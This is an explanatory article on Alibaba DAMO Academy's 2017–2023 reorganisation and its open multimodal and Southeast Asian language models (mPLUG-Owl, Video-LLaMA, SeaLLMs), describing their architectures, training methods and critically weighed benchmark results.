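# Alibaba DAMO Academy's multimodal and Southeast Asian language models after ChatGPT

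## DAMO Academy and the move of Alibaba's main language models to its cloud division, 2017 to 2023

DAMO Academy is the in-house research institute of Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. In 2023 and 2024 its researchers published several artificial-intelligence models that anyone could download. mPLUG-Owl answers questions about images, Video-LLaMA does the same for video, and SeaLLMs are a family of language models for Southeast Asia. Alibaba's main language model is Qwen (Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese), which the company launched in April 2023 through its cloud division, Alibaba Cloud. The laboratory that develops Qwen grew largely out of DAMO's teams, and DAMO had been training large models for several years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. DAMO ended up developing models in parallel with Qwen because of a reorganisation that took place mostly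 in the twelve months after December 2022.

### What Alibaba founded DAMO to do

Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, announced DAMO Academy on 11 October 2017 at the company's computing conference in Hangzhou. DAMO stands for Discovery, Adventure, Momentum and Outlook. Alibaba (2017) described a global research programme that would start with seven laboratories, in Beijing, Hangzhou, San Mateo, Bellevue, Moscow, Tel Aviv and Singapore. The laboratories would work on data intelligence, the internet of things, financial technology, quantum computing and human-machine interaction. Natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, was listed further down as one topic within those areas, alongside network security and computer vision. Jeff Zhang, the group's chief technology officer, became head of the academy and set out to hire 100 researchers, in addition to the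 roughly 25,000 engineers and scientists Alibaba already had.

Accounts differ on whether the $15 billion usually associated with DAMO was meant for the academy alone. Sun (2017), in *Alibaba Aims to Master the Laws of AI*, introduced it as a $15 billion academy. Alibaba said that, with the academy's founding, the company as a whole expected to spend more than $15 billion on research and development over three years, which could include a good deal of engineering outside DAMO. Guo (2017), in *Solving problems of the future*, reported that Ma had promised the money to DAMO as initial funding and required the institute to be profitable afterwards. If so, DAMO was never meant to be a pure research laboratory with an open-ended budget.

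Alibaba looked at institutions in Singapore in August 2017 and judged the city strong in cloud computing, data analytics and cloud hosting, according to Singapore Management University (SMU). Languages had little to do with Singapore's place on the list, at least at first.

By 2022 DAMO was working in many fields. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Shuts Quantum Computing Lab in Sign of Broader Cutback* (2023) mentioned the metaverse, robots and semiconductor design among its fields. DAMO also had a self-driving team and worked with Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company. Alibaba's driverless delivery vehicle had carried more than 10 million parcels by the end of March 2022, according to Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2022 Annual Report*.

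In that same report Alibaba cited a large AI model, M6, as its example of DAMO's work and called it the first in the world with up to 10 trillion parameters (the numbers in a network that training adjusts). M6 was a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some of the parameters are active at a time, so the figure is less comparable with other models' than it looks. It was still a serious early effort. Zhou Jingren, who led research at DAMO and later took charge of Qwen, said his teams began working on multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, in 2019. He explained why in an April 2025 interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost, translated in Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*. He was also responsible for search and recommendation on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, where a system had to combine pictures, descriptions, reviews and clicks to understand a product.

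On 3 November 2022, less than four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Alibaba Cloud opened ModelScope, a website for sharing AI models. It launched with more than 300 vision, language and audio models that DAMO had developed over five years (Alibaba, 2022). Two of the larger ones were Tongyi, a five-billion-parameter model that turned text into images, and OFA, a six-billion-parameter model that could caption pictures and answer questions about them. DAMO was therefore already building and sharing models that combined images and text, as it would later, but Alibaba did not yet have a general-purpose chatbot for the public.

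### The reshuffle of December 2022 and the formation of Tongyi Lab

Jeff Zhang (Zhang Jianfeng in Chinese) ran both DAMO and Alibaba's cloud division until the end of 2022. That summer Alibaba listed him as head of DAMO and president of Alibaba Cloud Intelligence, the cloud division's full name. On 29 December Daniel Zhang, the group's chairman and chief executive, told staff by email that he would run the cloud division himself. Jeff Zhang would keep DAMO and concentrate on cutting-edge technology, according to the summary of the email in Pandaily's *Alibaba Reshuffles Cloud Business and DAMO Academy*. The Caixin reporter Ward Zhou (2022) added in *Alibaba CEO Takes Charge of Key Cloud Business in Executive Reshuffle* that Jeff Zhang also kept the T-Head chip unit and the internet-of-things department.

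Zhou Jingren's appointment drew less notice but mattered most for language models. He became chief technology officer of the cloud division and vice president of DAMO at the same time.

Reporters at the time attributed the reshuffle to trouble in the cloud division, whose revenue growth had fallen to 4 per cent and whose share of the Chinese market was slipping. On 18 December a failure in Hong Kong had also knocked out its services for more than twelve hours. ChatGPT was then a month old, and DAMO was following the technology. The academy's yearly forecast of technology trends, which Alibaba published in January 2023, listed generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or sound) first. But this does not show that language models caused the change of managers.

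The date when the research teams themselves moved is harder to establish. According to City News Service's *Tech Chief of Alibaba's Qwen Team Abruptly Steps Down* (2026), Alibaba consolidated DAMO's language and vision teams into Alibaba Cloud in late 2022 to form Tongyi Lab. Lin Junyang, who had joined DAMO straight from university in 2019, became technical leader of Qwen. Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026) gives the same date for the merger, but only in an AI-generated digest of the article, which also misdates Lin's March 2026 resignation, once to 2025 and once to 2024. Both pieces appeared within a week of the resignation, more than three years after the merger, and describe the merger so similarly that they may well share a source.

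In March 2023, three months after Alibaba's main language-model work had supposedly left DAMO, Pandaily's *Alibaba’s DAMO Academy Leaders Take Charge in AI Development* relayed an account by the Chinese outlet Work Bonus that DAMO now had three laboratories building large language models. Huang Fei, formerly of IBM and Facebook, headed the Language Technology Laboratory, and Zhao Deli ran the Visual Intelligence Laboratory. Zhou Jingren was the official head of the Intelligent Computing Laboratory, though a younger researcher named Zhou Chang led it in practice. Zhou Jingren also led the overall language-model project, which was already called Tongyi.

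Alibaba's public record has no obvious dated statement of when Tongyi Lab was founded. Pandaily and Caixin reported only the changes of managers from the December email. In the 2025 interview, Zhou, who headed the lab, traced the company's AI history from a 2014 data-science institute through DAMO and M6 to Qwen, but did not say when the lab was founded.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Zhou was in charge of the work in both and held office on both sides, so a laboratory could have answered to the cloud division's technology chief while still using DAMO's name. Alibaba could also have decided on the merger in December and carried it out over the following months. Both explanations fit what is known, but neither gives a single date. The eventual outcome is clearer, since the vision researchers now appear on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models,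 as the Alibaba TongYi Vision Intelligence Lab. In April 2026 Alibaba upgraded Tongyi Lab to a business unit, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026).

### The first Qwen models

Alibaba Cloud unveiled Tongyi Qianwen on 11 April 2023 (Alibaba Cloud, 2023). The model worked in Chinese and English, and the company planned to put it first into DingTalk, its workplace app, and its Tmall Genie smart speakers. Business customers in China could apply to test it and would later be able to adapt it with their own data. Zhou spoke at the launch as the cloud division's chief technology officer. The announcement did not mention DAMO, and Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2023 Annual Report* again credited Alibaba Cloud with the model.

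(The name can confuse. "Tongyi" was the text-to-image model of 2022, then the label for a whole framework of Alibaba models, and finally the name of the laboratory. Tongyi Qianwen, or Qwen, is the language model.)

Zhou's reasons for keeping the model in the cloud division are as much commercial as scientific. He told LatePost that a weak model makes the cloud's AI services less attractive, and that a strong model on a poor cloud costs customers too much to run. LatePost also reminded him of a 2023 remark that research, technology and product could no longer stay as far apart as before. Zhou headed this arrangement, so he had an interest in defending it, but his argument does explain why a separate research institute would have seemed an awkward place for the company's main model.

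Qwen was a closed service at launch. In August 2023 Alibaba decided to release Qwen models openly, and on 25 August it released two models that could answer questions about images (Confino, 2023, *China leaps forward in the A.I. arms race*). DAMO's researchers were also working in this area. Alibaba Cloud released Qwen 2.0 later that year, according to Alibaba's own timeline of 2023.

### What else DAMO lost in 2023

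In March 2023 Alibaba announced that it would split into six units, each responsible for its own profits and losses. DAMO did not obviously fit this structure. In May its self-driving team moved to Cainiao, as an Alibaba Cloud spokeswoman confirmed to Qu in *Alibaba transfers autonomous driving team at DAMO Academy to logistics arm*. Only some of the staff moved. Qu cited a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian, whose anonymous sources said the rest had lost their jobs or gone elsewhere in the company. The spokeswoman did not answer questions about lay-offs. Although Alibaba owns Qu's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, the paper described DAMO's own future as uncertain.

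DAMO closed its quantum laboratory in November. Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had set up the laboratory in July 2015, before DAMO existed, according to Yushuo Zhang's *Alibaba’s Damo Academy Hands Quantum Lab to Zhejiang University* (Yicai, 2023). DAMO gave the laboratory and its equipment to Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and presented this as support for quantum research. Zhang also reported a rumour that the laboratory had cost too much and that most of its 30 or so former staff had already found other jobs. *Alibaba's research arm shuts quantum computing lab amid restructuring* (Reuters, 2023) instead cited a source who said the university would try to recruit them. Eddie Wu, chief executive since September, was by then sorting Alibaba's businesses into "core" and "non-core". A DAMO spokesperson told Reuters that the academy still aimed to lead in AI research.

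These departures probably happened for nearly opposite reasons. Self-driving and quantum computing were expensive and far from covering their costs, while the language and vision teams had become too important to the cloud business to leave in a research institute.

### The two groups behind the DAMO models

Language research continued at DAMO. Lidong Bing led a language group in Singapore, one of the academy's seven original sites, which made Video-LLaMA and SeaLLMs. A separate team, called mPLUG after its models, worked on combining images with text and made mPLUG-Owl. The two teams shared an employer, but their models are separate lines of work, and a result for one is little evidence about the other. The academy was already interested in both teams' subjects. Pandaily's March 2023 account had listed multilingual applications and the joint understanding of text and images among the interests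 of Huang Fei's team.

Each group built on a large language model that someone else had already trained, rather than training one from scratch.

### How one group builds on another's model

A language model is a neural network that estimates what comes next in a text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are pieces of text that may be as short as a single byte or as long as a whole word. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a text of *n* tokens is then the product of the steps:

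P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here P(t₂ | t₁) means the probability of the second token given the first. In training, a computer goes through a huge amount of text, adjusting the parameters a little at a time so that the tokens that came next get higher probabilities. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

This first, very expensive stage is pre-training. Zhou explained its appeal in the LatePost interview. Earlier systems needed labelled data for one specific problem, and a network that recognised faces was little help in recognising objects. A pre-trained network learns from broad data first and can then adapt to many tasks. The trained network can serve as a base model, which other groups can build on if they have access to its parameters, or weights. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for download,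 even if the training data and code stay secret. Llama, from the American company Meta, is a well-known example.

A language model that has only been pre-trained continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. For example, it may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model further on example requests paired with good answers. It needs far less data than pre-training, so a small team can do it.

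A language model cannot read pixels, so handling images requires an encoder, a network that turns a picture, a video frame or a sound into lists of numbers that another network can use. A connecting layer then converts those lists into the form in which the language model represents its tokens, so the model can treat the picture as if it were text. The combined system keeps the language model's general abilities. *From Multi-Modal Pre-Training to Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this approach with earlier multimodal models, which still needed separate fine-tuning for their tasks.

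Builders seldom train all the parts at once. They often freeze some, leaving those parameters unchanged while others are trained. A team might freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the connection between them, then unfreeze part of the language model for instruction tuning. Freezing saves computing power and preserves what the base model has already learned, but a frozen part cannot learn anything new, so the language model cannot use details that a frozen encoder fails to capture.

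## Models that answer questions about images and video, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that its new model, GPT-4, could answer questions about images, but did not explain how. Several research groups tried to build a similar ability by joining an open language model to an existing image encoder. The mPLUG team released its version, mPLUG-Owl, in April 2023, the same month as Alibaba Cloud's first Qwen model. *mPLUG-Owl* (Ye, Xu et al., 2023) lists DAMO Academy as the affiliation of all 18 authors. They include Huang Fei and Zhou Jingren, although Zhou had been the cloud division's chief technology officer since December 2022.

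### From a picture to an answer

mPLUG-Owl has about 7.2 billion parameters, nearly all of them in its language model. Its encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. The encoder takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into squares of 14 by 14. That makes 16 rows of 16, or 256 squares, and the encoder produces a list of 1,024 numbers for each.

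Reading all 256 lists would be slow, because the language model compares every token with every other, so the work grows roughly with the square of the length. The mPLUG team therefore put a smaller network, the visual abstractor, before the language model. The abstractor starts with a fixed number of "learnable tokens", lists of numbers that training adjusts in the same way as the parameters. In each layer, the abstractor weights the squares of the picture separately for each learnable token and uses the weighted average to update that token's numbers. After the last layer, the learnable tokens hold a summary of the picture, and only this summary goes to the language model with the user's question.

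*mPLUG-Owl2*, the next paper by the same team (Ye, Xu and colleagues), gives the clearest account of the saving. With *P* squares, *K* learnable tokens and *L* tokens of text, the work falls from about (*P* + *L*)² to (*K* + *L*)². If *P* is 256, *K* is 64 and the question has 50 tokens, the model makes 12,996 comparisons instead of 93,636, or about a seventh as many. Using too few learnable tokens loses too much of the picture. On VQAv2, a common test of questions about photographs, mPLUG-Owl2 scored 58.3 per cent with 8 learnable tokens and 76.8 per cent with 64. Doubling the number again did not help.

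mPLUG-Owl started from Meta's LLaMA-7B, a language model without instruction tuning. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, similar systems that became its main rivals, started from Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that other researchers had already tuned on conversations.

### Two stages of training

In the first stage, the team kept LLaMA frozen and trained the encoder and the abstractor on captioned pictures, mostly from the web. The system had to predict each caption from its picture, and it could improve only by giving LLaMA a better summary of the picture. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA had frozen their encoders, which Ye and colleagues thought left too few adjustable parameters to connect complicated pictures with language.

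The reported training total of about 104 billion tokens is probably an upper limit. It matches 50,000 steps of 4,096 picture-caption pairs if every pair is counted at the maximum length of 512 tokens, but most web captions are much shorter. The number of pairs, about 205 million including any repeats, is a better measure of the amount of training.

The second stage was instruction tuning, on 242,000 text-only examples and 150,000 about images. The team took all of them from other groups' public collections. It did not retrain LLaMA's own parameters but used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds a small correction to a frozen network. If *W* is one of the network's large tables of parameters, LoRA replaces it with

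*W* + *BA*

where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* a short, wide one. Training changes only *B* and *A*. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has almost 17 million parameters, but if *B* is 8 columns wide and *A* is 8 rows high, the two have only 65,536 between them. The correction is cheap to train, and the original model stays intact underneath.

It is unclear what happened to the abstractor in this stage. In their abstract and introduction, Ye and colleagues write that they trained it along with the LoRA tables. In the method section they write that they froze the entire model and used LoRA to adapt the language model. The difference matters to anyone who wants to reproduce the work, since it decides whether the picture summaries could adapt to users' questions or only to captions. (The team also gives two different learning rates for the first stage, so it may simply have written the paper in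 a hurry.)

### Conflicting tests of mPLUG-Owl

To compare their model, mPLUG-Owl, with others, Ye and colleagues built OwlEval, a test of 82 questions about 50 images. They graded every answer themselves from A to D. mPLUG-Owl got an A or B on 66 questions, and MiniGPT-4, the best of the other models, did so on 54.

That is a gap of about 15 percentage points on a very small test. If the questions were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 7 points, so luck would be an unlikely but possible explanation. However, many questions share an image, so they are not independent. I worry more about who did the grading than about how coarse it was. The model's developers judged open-ended answers, and they do not describe hiding which model wrote each one.

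In their favour, they took 46 of the 50 images from other groups' papers, including 21 from the MiniGPT-4 paper, which left them less room to choose images that suited their own model.

Ye and colleagues also used OwlEval to test which parts of the training mattered. With the full training, the model's answers showed an adequate understanding of the picture in 95.2 per cent of the relevant cases. This fell to 47.6 per cent without the first stage and 38.1 per cent without the second. Generous grading is unlikely to explain drops that large, so both stages were probably necessary. The evidence is much weaker for their claim that image instructions also improve answers to text-only questions. ChatGPT graded 80 such answers, and the model's total rose from 86.1 to 86.7 per cent of ChatGPT's own score.

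The team acknowledged that the model read numbers in pictures poorly, could not keep track of four images at once, and gave no usable answer in three of the document examples.

A month later, Li, Du and colleagues (2023), at Renmin University of China and the Chinese company Meituan, published a less flattering test in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. The paper studied how often models describe objects that are not in the picture. Its test, POPE, asks simple questions, such as whether there is a car in the image. It uses 500 photographs with six questions each, and the right answer is "yes" half the time. The absent objects are random, common, or usually found alongside something in the picture, as a keyboard is with a laptop.

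mPLUG-Owl got between 50.6 and 53.3 per cent right, depending on the list. It answered "yes" to at least 96 per cent of the questions, and a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 50. MiniGPT-4 scored between 66.6 and 77.8 per cent, which reverses the order on OwlEval. InstructBLIP, the best model in the study, scored between 74.4 and 88.7.

A model that processes a picture well could still fail POPE because it tends to agree with the user. But mPLUG-Owl also did badly when Li and colleagues asked it for a brief description. At least one object that was not in the picture appeared in 76.8 per cent of its descriptions, compared with 31.5 per cent of MiniGPT-4's, which were longer on average.

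POPE tests only whether a model can tell which objects are present, and Li and colleagues warned against treating it as a measure of overall ability. Broader tests gave mixed results. In scores the mPLUG team collected for its second paper, mPLUG-Owl beat MiniGPT-4 46.6 to 23.0 on MMBench but lost 34.0 to 42.8 on SEED-Bench. It is hard to say which model was better, but mPLUG-Owl was clearly unreliable about what a picture contained. POPE has long outlasted the models it first tested, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses it.

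### Video-LLaMA's two branches

In June 2023, Lidong Bing's group in Singapore introduced Video-LLaMA in *An Instruction-tuned Audio-Visual Language Model for Video Understanding* (Zhang, Li and Bing, 2023). The model processes a clip's images and sound in separate branches and combines them only in the language model.

In the visual branch, a frozen image encoder processes frames one at a time. The group took both the encoder and the Q-Former (query transformer) from BLIP-2, an earlier image model. Much like mPLUG-Owl's abstractor, a Q-Former uses a fixed set of learnable queries to collect information from the encoder's output.

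Since the encoder handles each frame alone, its output contains nothing about the order of the frames, and a door opening would look the same as a door closing. Video-LLaMA therefore adds to each frame's output a position embedding, a list of numbers that represents the frame's place in the sequence. A second network, the video Q-Former, then condenses the outputs for all the frames into a fixed number of lists. A linear layer, a single multiplication by a table of parameters, converts these lists to the length that the language model uses for its tokens.

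The group kept the language model frozen and trained the position embeddings, the video Q-Former and the linear layer, first on captioned stock videos and pictures and then on instructions. It treated each picture as a one-frame video.

Sound was harder because there were few recordings with written descriptions. The group got around this with ImageBind, an encoder that Meta had trained to give similar lists of numbers to related things in different forms, such as a photograph of a dog and a recording of barking. Zhang and colleagues used captioned visual data to train an audio Q-Former and another linear layer to translate ImageBind's output for the language model. In the finished system, ImageBind receives two-second pieces of the soundtrack instead. If the numbers for barking are close enough to those for a dog, the layers trained on visual data should translate them correctly too.

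(One sentence in the introduction mentions training on audio captions, but the group states in its method section that this branch never trained on audio.)

This method probably works best for sounds with a visible source. It offers no obvious way to understand speech, since what people say in a video often has little to do with what is on screen.

Zhang and colleagues gave examples but no benchmark scores. In one example, the model recognised applause on the soundtrack and a man playing the saxophone in the picture. In another, it correctly described the direction of a moving boat. The group called the system an early prototype and said that it had too little training data, that the data were of poor quality, that it could not handle long videos such as films, and that it inherited the language model's tendency to make things up.

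### Blank videos and guesswork

Outside researchers supplied the missing numbers. *MVBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has 20 kinds of multiple-choice question, with 200 questions of each kind, that should take more than a single video frame to answer. Most clips last 5 to 35 seconds.

Video-LLaMA got 34.1 per cent right, and mPLUG-Owl, which can also take video frames, got 29.7. Random guessing would give 27.3. A language model that received blank videos and had to rely on the wording of the questions scored 34.7 per cent, slightly more than Video-LLaMA did with the real videos. On questions about the direction of movement, Video-LLaMA scored 22.5 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the example with the boat was not typical.

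Li and colleagues were promoting their own model, VideoChat2, which scored 51.1 per cent. Some of its training questions resembled those in the test, but it still scored 49.3 per cent without the most similar data. The blank-video result is an imperfect control because it came from a stripped-down VideoChat2, not Video-LLaMA. However, both models used the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, and other video models of the time did little better than Video-LLaMA.

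MVBench did not test understanding of sound. DAMO's own follow-up paper, *VideoLLaMA 2* (Cheng, Leng and colleagues, 2024), provides the best evidence on that. On VGGSound, a collection of clips with recognisable sounds, the first Video-LLaMA scored 40.8 per cent, ahead of two similar systems at 36.1 and 32.7 per cent. The audio branch may therefore have helped, though the pictures in the clips could also have contributed.

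### The later versions

Both teams brought out two more generations. The affiliations and base models changed along the way:

| Model | Affiliation on the paper | Language model underneath |
|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | DAMO Academy | LLaMA (Meta) |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Alibaba Group | LLaMA 2 (Meta) |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | Alibaba Group | Qwen2 |
| Video-LLaMA | DAMO Academy | Vicuna, based on LLaMA |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | DAMO Academy | Mistral and Mixtral; Qwen2 in some variants |
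| VideoLLaMA 3 | DAMO Academy | Qwen2.5 |

The mPLUG team's change of affiliation is consistent with the move of DAMO's language and vision teams into the cloud division. It does not prove that this team moved, because "Alibaba Group" could refer to either DAMO or the cloud division.

mPLUG-Owl2 dealt with a side effect of training on images, which can make a language model worse at text. The team gave image tokens and text tokens separate parameters in some parts of the language model and let them share the rest. With this change, the score on MMLU, a broad exam in text form, rose from 51.6 to 52.8 per cent. On VQAv2 the gain was 0.6 points. Simply using sharper pictures, 448 pixels wide instead of 224, added 2.6.

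Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed mPLUG-Owl3 to handle long videos and large sets of images. They stopped placing image tokens in the text and instead had four layers of the language model draw information from the images while processing the words, which saves memory. The model scored 53.5 per cent on VideoMME, a test with videos of up to an hour, against 47.9 for a version of VideoLLaMA 2. It also scored 88.2 on POPE, so the team had largely fixed the first model's most obvious fault. But when the team hid the relevant image among 399 others, accuracy fell to 28.6 per cent. The team had left the image encoder frozen this time for lack of computing resources.

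In VideoLLaMA 2, Cheng and colleagues replaced the video Q-Former with a convolution because the Q-Former's queries do not reliably keep information in the order of the frames. A convolution merges neighbouring pieces of the video and leaves them in sequence. Merging blocks of two by two by two, across height, width and time, reduces the 4,608 pieces from eight frames to 576. The group compared several ways of merging but did not include the old Q-Former, so its reason for the change is plausible but untested. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.6 per cent on MVBench, 20 points more than the first version. Part of that gain may come from its training data, which included one of the collections from which MVBench takes its questions. This time the group also trained the audio branch on real sound.

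Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained VideoLLaMA 3 mostly on still images, reasoning that good captioned images are easier to find than good captioned videos. Its encoder accepts images of any size, and the system discards parts of a video frame that have barely changed since the previous frame. It has no audio branch. The authors include Zhao Deli, who had run DAMO's Visual Intelligence Laboratory in 2023, so not all of the academy's vision researchers had left.

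VideoLLaMA3 depended heavily on Qwen. The smaller version, VideoLLaMA3-2B, uses the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, according to the model card, DAMO-NLP-SG's *VideoLLaMA 3*, though Zhang and colleagues call it "Qwen2.5-2B" in the paper. They also used Qwen2-VL-72B, a large Qwen model that handles images and video, to write some of the training questions and answers. VideoLLaMA3-2B beat the Qwen team's own model of the same size, Qwen2-VL-2B, on all 12 video measures for which the paper gives both scores. On VideoMME without subtitles, it scored 59.6 per cent and Qwen2-VL-2B scored 55.6 per cent. However, DAMO's researchers ran many of the Qwen tests themselves, and Qwen2-VL was an older generation than the Qwen2.5 in their own model.

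These comparisons are almost two years old, so they cannot show which open video model is best in December 2026. Researchers are also still asking whether high scores mean a model has used the video. *Accuracy Without Grounding* (2026) examines this problem in current video benchmarks, three years after a model given blank videos matched Video-LLaMA.

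## SeaLLMs for Southeast Asian languages, 2023 to 2025

Lidong Bing's group in Singapore released SeaLLMs in late 2023, again starting from other companies' open weights. The first paper, by Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), covers English, Chinese and eight regional languages: Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Malay, Tagalog, Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The group later added versions 2 and 2.5 to the paper.

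### The cost of a Khmer sentence

Language models of the time handled Southeast Asian languages badly, partly because there was little text to train on and partly because of how the models divide text into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while Khmer words stay in fragments. A Khmer character takes up three bytes in the standard encoding, so one letter can take up three tokens.

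Nguyen and colleagues compared texts with the same meaning in different languages. Their baseline is the length of the English text in ChatGPT's tokens:

| Language | ChatGPT's tokenizer | Llama's | SeaLLM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Indonesian | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.36 |
| Thai | 9.09 | 5.10 | 1.87 |
| Khmer | 15.56 | 12.14 | 2.67 |
| Burmese | 17.11 | 9.85 | 1.93 |

Take an English text of 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words. In Khmer it needs about 3,640 tokens with Llama's tokenizer. Llama 2 can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, including its own answer, which leaves room for a reply of about 30 words. With SeaLLM's tokenizer the same text needs about 800 tokens. (For Thai, the paper's text gives 4.29 and 1.57 instead of the table's 5.10 and 1.87. The figures agree if the text counts from Llama's English tokens rather than ChatGPT's.)

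The group did this by adding tokens from NLLB, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages, to Llama's vocabulary of 32,000. A program splits a document with Llama's tokenizer and checks each pair of neighbouring tokens. If NLLB's vocabulary contains the joined pair, the program merges the two tokens and adds the result to a list of new tokens. It repeats this until it finds nothing new. If Llama splits *makanan*, Indonesian for "food", into *mak*, *an* and *an*, the program might first form *makan* ("eat") and then *makanan*, listing both.

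Finally, the program removes tokens that appear too rarely. This also keeps out new tokens from languages Llama already handles, such as English, because those tokens could disrupt what the model has learned. Version 2.5 skipped this procedure because its base model, Google's Gemma, already had a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens.

### Four stages of training

The model could not use the new tokens until training had given them useful numerical values, so the first stage was continued pre-training on web pages, news, Wikipedia and some scholarly texts in the region's languages. The group mixed in high-quality English text so that the model would retain what it had learned, and trained it on the best documents again near the end.

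Instruction tuning came next, but most of the available examples were in English and could have outweighed those in the smaller languages. The group therefore first trained the model in a hybrid stage, on raw text together with a large share of the English examples, and then tuned it on a more balanced multilingual set. Some examples in this set came from local websites. Others were translations or the output of language models, which native speakers checked and edited. Nguyen and colleagues found this checking and editing more efficient than having people write answers from scratch.

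The last stage of training required pairs of answers labelled to show which was better. Developers often pay people to label these pairs or use a stronger model such as GPT-4. With ChatGPT's tokenizer, using a stronger model could have cost up to 17 times as much for Southeast Asian languages as for English, so the group had SeaLLM judge its own answers. SeaLLM wrote two answers to each question and chose between them using criteria written by people. It then chose again with the answers in the opposite order, and the group discarded the pair if the choice changed. The group used the remaining pairs for direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

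Swapping the order of the answers removes a bias towards whichever comes first, but a model that writes poor Lao is probably still a poor judge of it. Nguyen and colleagues write that this stage improved the model significantly, but they do not give scores from before and after it.

### Versions 1 to 2.5 against GPT-3.5

The group tested its models on M3Exam, a collection of real school exam questions that it had compiled earlier. These are the percentages of correct answers:

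| Model | Base model | English | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | | 75.5 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | | 61.2 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 23.7 |
| SeaLLM-13B-v1 | Llama 2 | 62.7 | 46.5 | 39.3 | 36.4 |
| SeaLLM-7B-v2 | Mistral | 70.9 | 51.2 | 42.3 | 35.5 |
| SeaLLM-7B-v2.5 | Gemma | 76.9 | 63.1 | 48.6 | 46.9 |

Comparing version 1 with Llama 2 is the most informative, because the two differ only in the group's own training. That training raised the score by almost 13 points in Thai and more than 6 in Vietnamese. It lowered the score by less than a point on MMLU, the English exam that the mPLUG team also used.

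Version 2.5 beat GPT-3.5 in Thai and Vietnamese but scored just below it in Indonesian, and on MMLU it scored 64.1 to GPT-3.5's 70.0. Much of its improvement over version 2 probably came from its base model, Google's Gemma-7B. Version 2 averaged 43.0 per cent in the three Southeast Asian languages. In the group's later tests, Gemma-7B averaged 51.0 per cent without any regional training, and version 2.5 averaged 54.1 per cent.

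The gains were larger in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, version 2.5 solved 62.0 per cent in Thai, compared with 35.8 per cent for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was still ahead in English, by 80.8 to 78.5. On MATH, a harder set, version 2 scored below GPT-3.5 in Vietnamese and Indonesian, but version 2.5 scored above it. The group had added many synthetic maths problems to the training data, some paraphrased or translated. The tests outside English were also translations, so they are weak evidence of how well the models would handle problems written by Thai or Vietnamese teachers.

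Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that the models still invented facts, and that in Burmese and Lao their output sometimes broke down altogether.

### Training a thousandth of the model

For SeaLLMs 3, released in 2024, the group switched to Qwen2, from Alibaba's own cloud division, and added Tamil and Javanese. It also changed its training method to train only the parts of the network that matter most for each language. Zhang, Chan and colleagues explain in *SeaLLMs 3* (2025) that they did this because text in the smaller languages is scarce and ordinary continued pre-training can damage a model's English and Chinese.

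The method comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, a study by several of the same researchers. They define a neuron as one row or column in a table of parameters. To find out how much a neuron *N* matters for a document, they compare the output of its layer with and without it:

importance of *N* = ‖output without *N* − output with *N*‖

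The bars stand for the length of the difference between the two lists of numbers. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its importance exceeds a set threshold for every document in a sample of that language. Testing neurons one by one would take too long, so the researchers found a way to calculate the importance of many at once.

When they switched off the neurons they had found, about 0.13 per cent of the total, Vicuna's average score for summarising texts in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian fell from 26.6 to 0.37. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons made no difference. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) used a different method and also found that a model's ability in a language depends mostly on a small group of neurons.

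To build SeaLLMs 3, the group identified the neurons for each Southeast Asian language and trained only those, leaving out the neurons for English and Chinese. This produced a separate model for each language, which the group then merged into one. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they combined the parameters, but they argue that merging works because the neurons for different languages do not influence one another. That claim is probably too strong, since Zhao and colleagues had found that related languages share some neurons.

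Showing that a model needs certain neurons does not prove that training them is the best way to improve it. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tuned such neurons in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo and found no improvement. Tuning random neurons gave similar results. However, they trained on English examples of a task and tested the models in other languages, whereas DAMO's group trained on text in the languages it wanted to improve. The 2025 result is a reason for caution about the method, but it does not show that the method failed in SeaLLMs 3.

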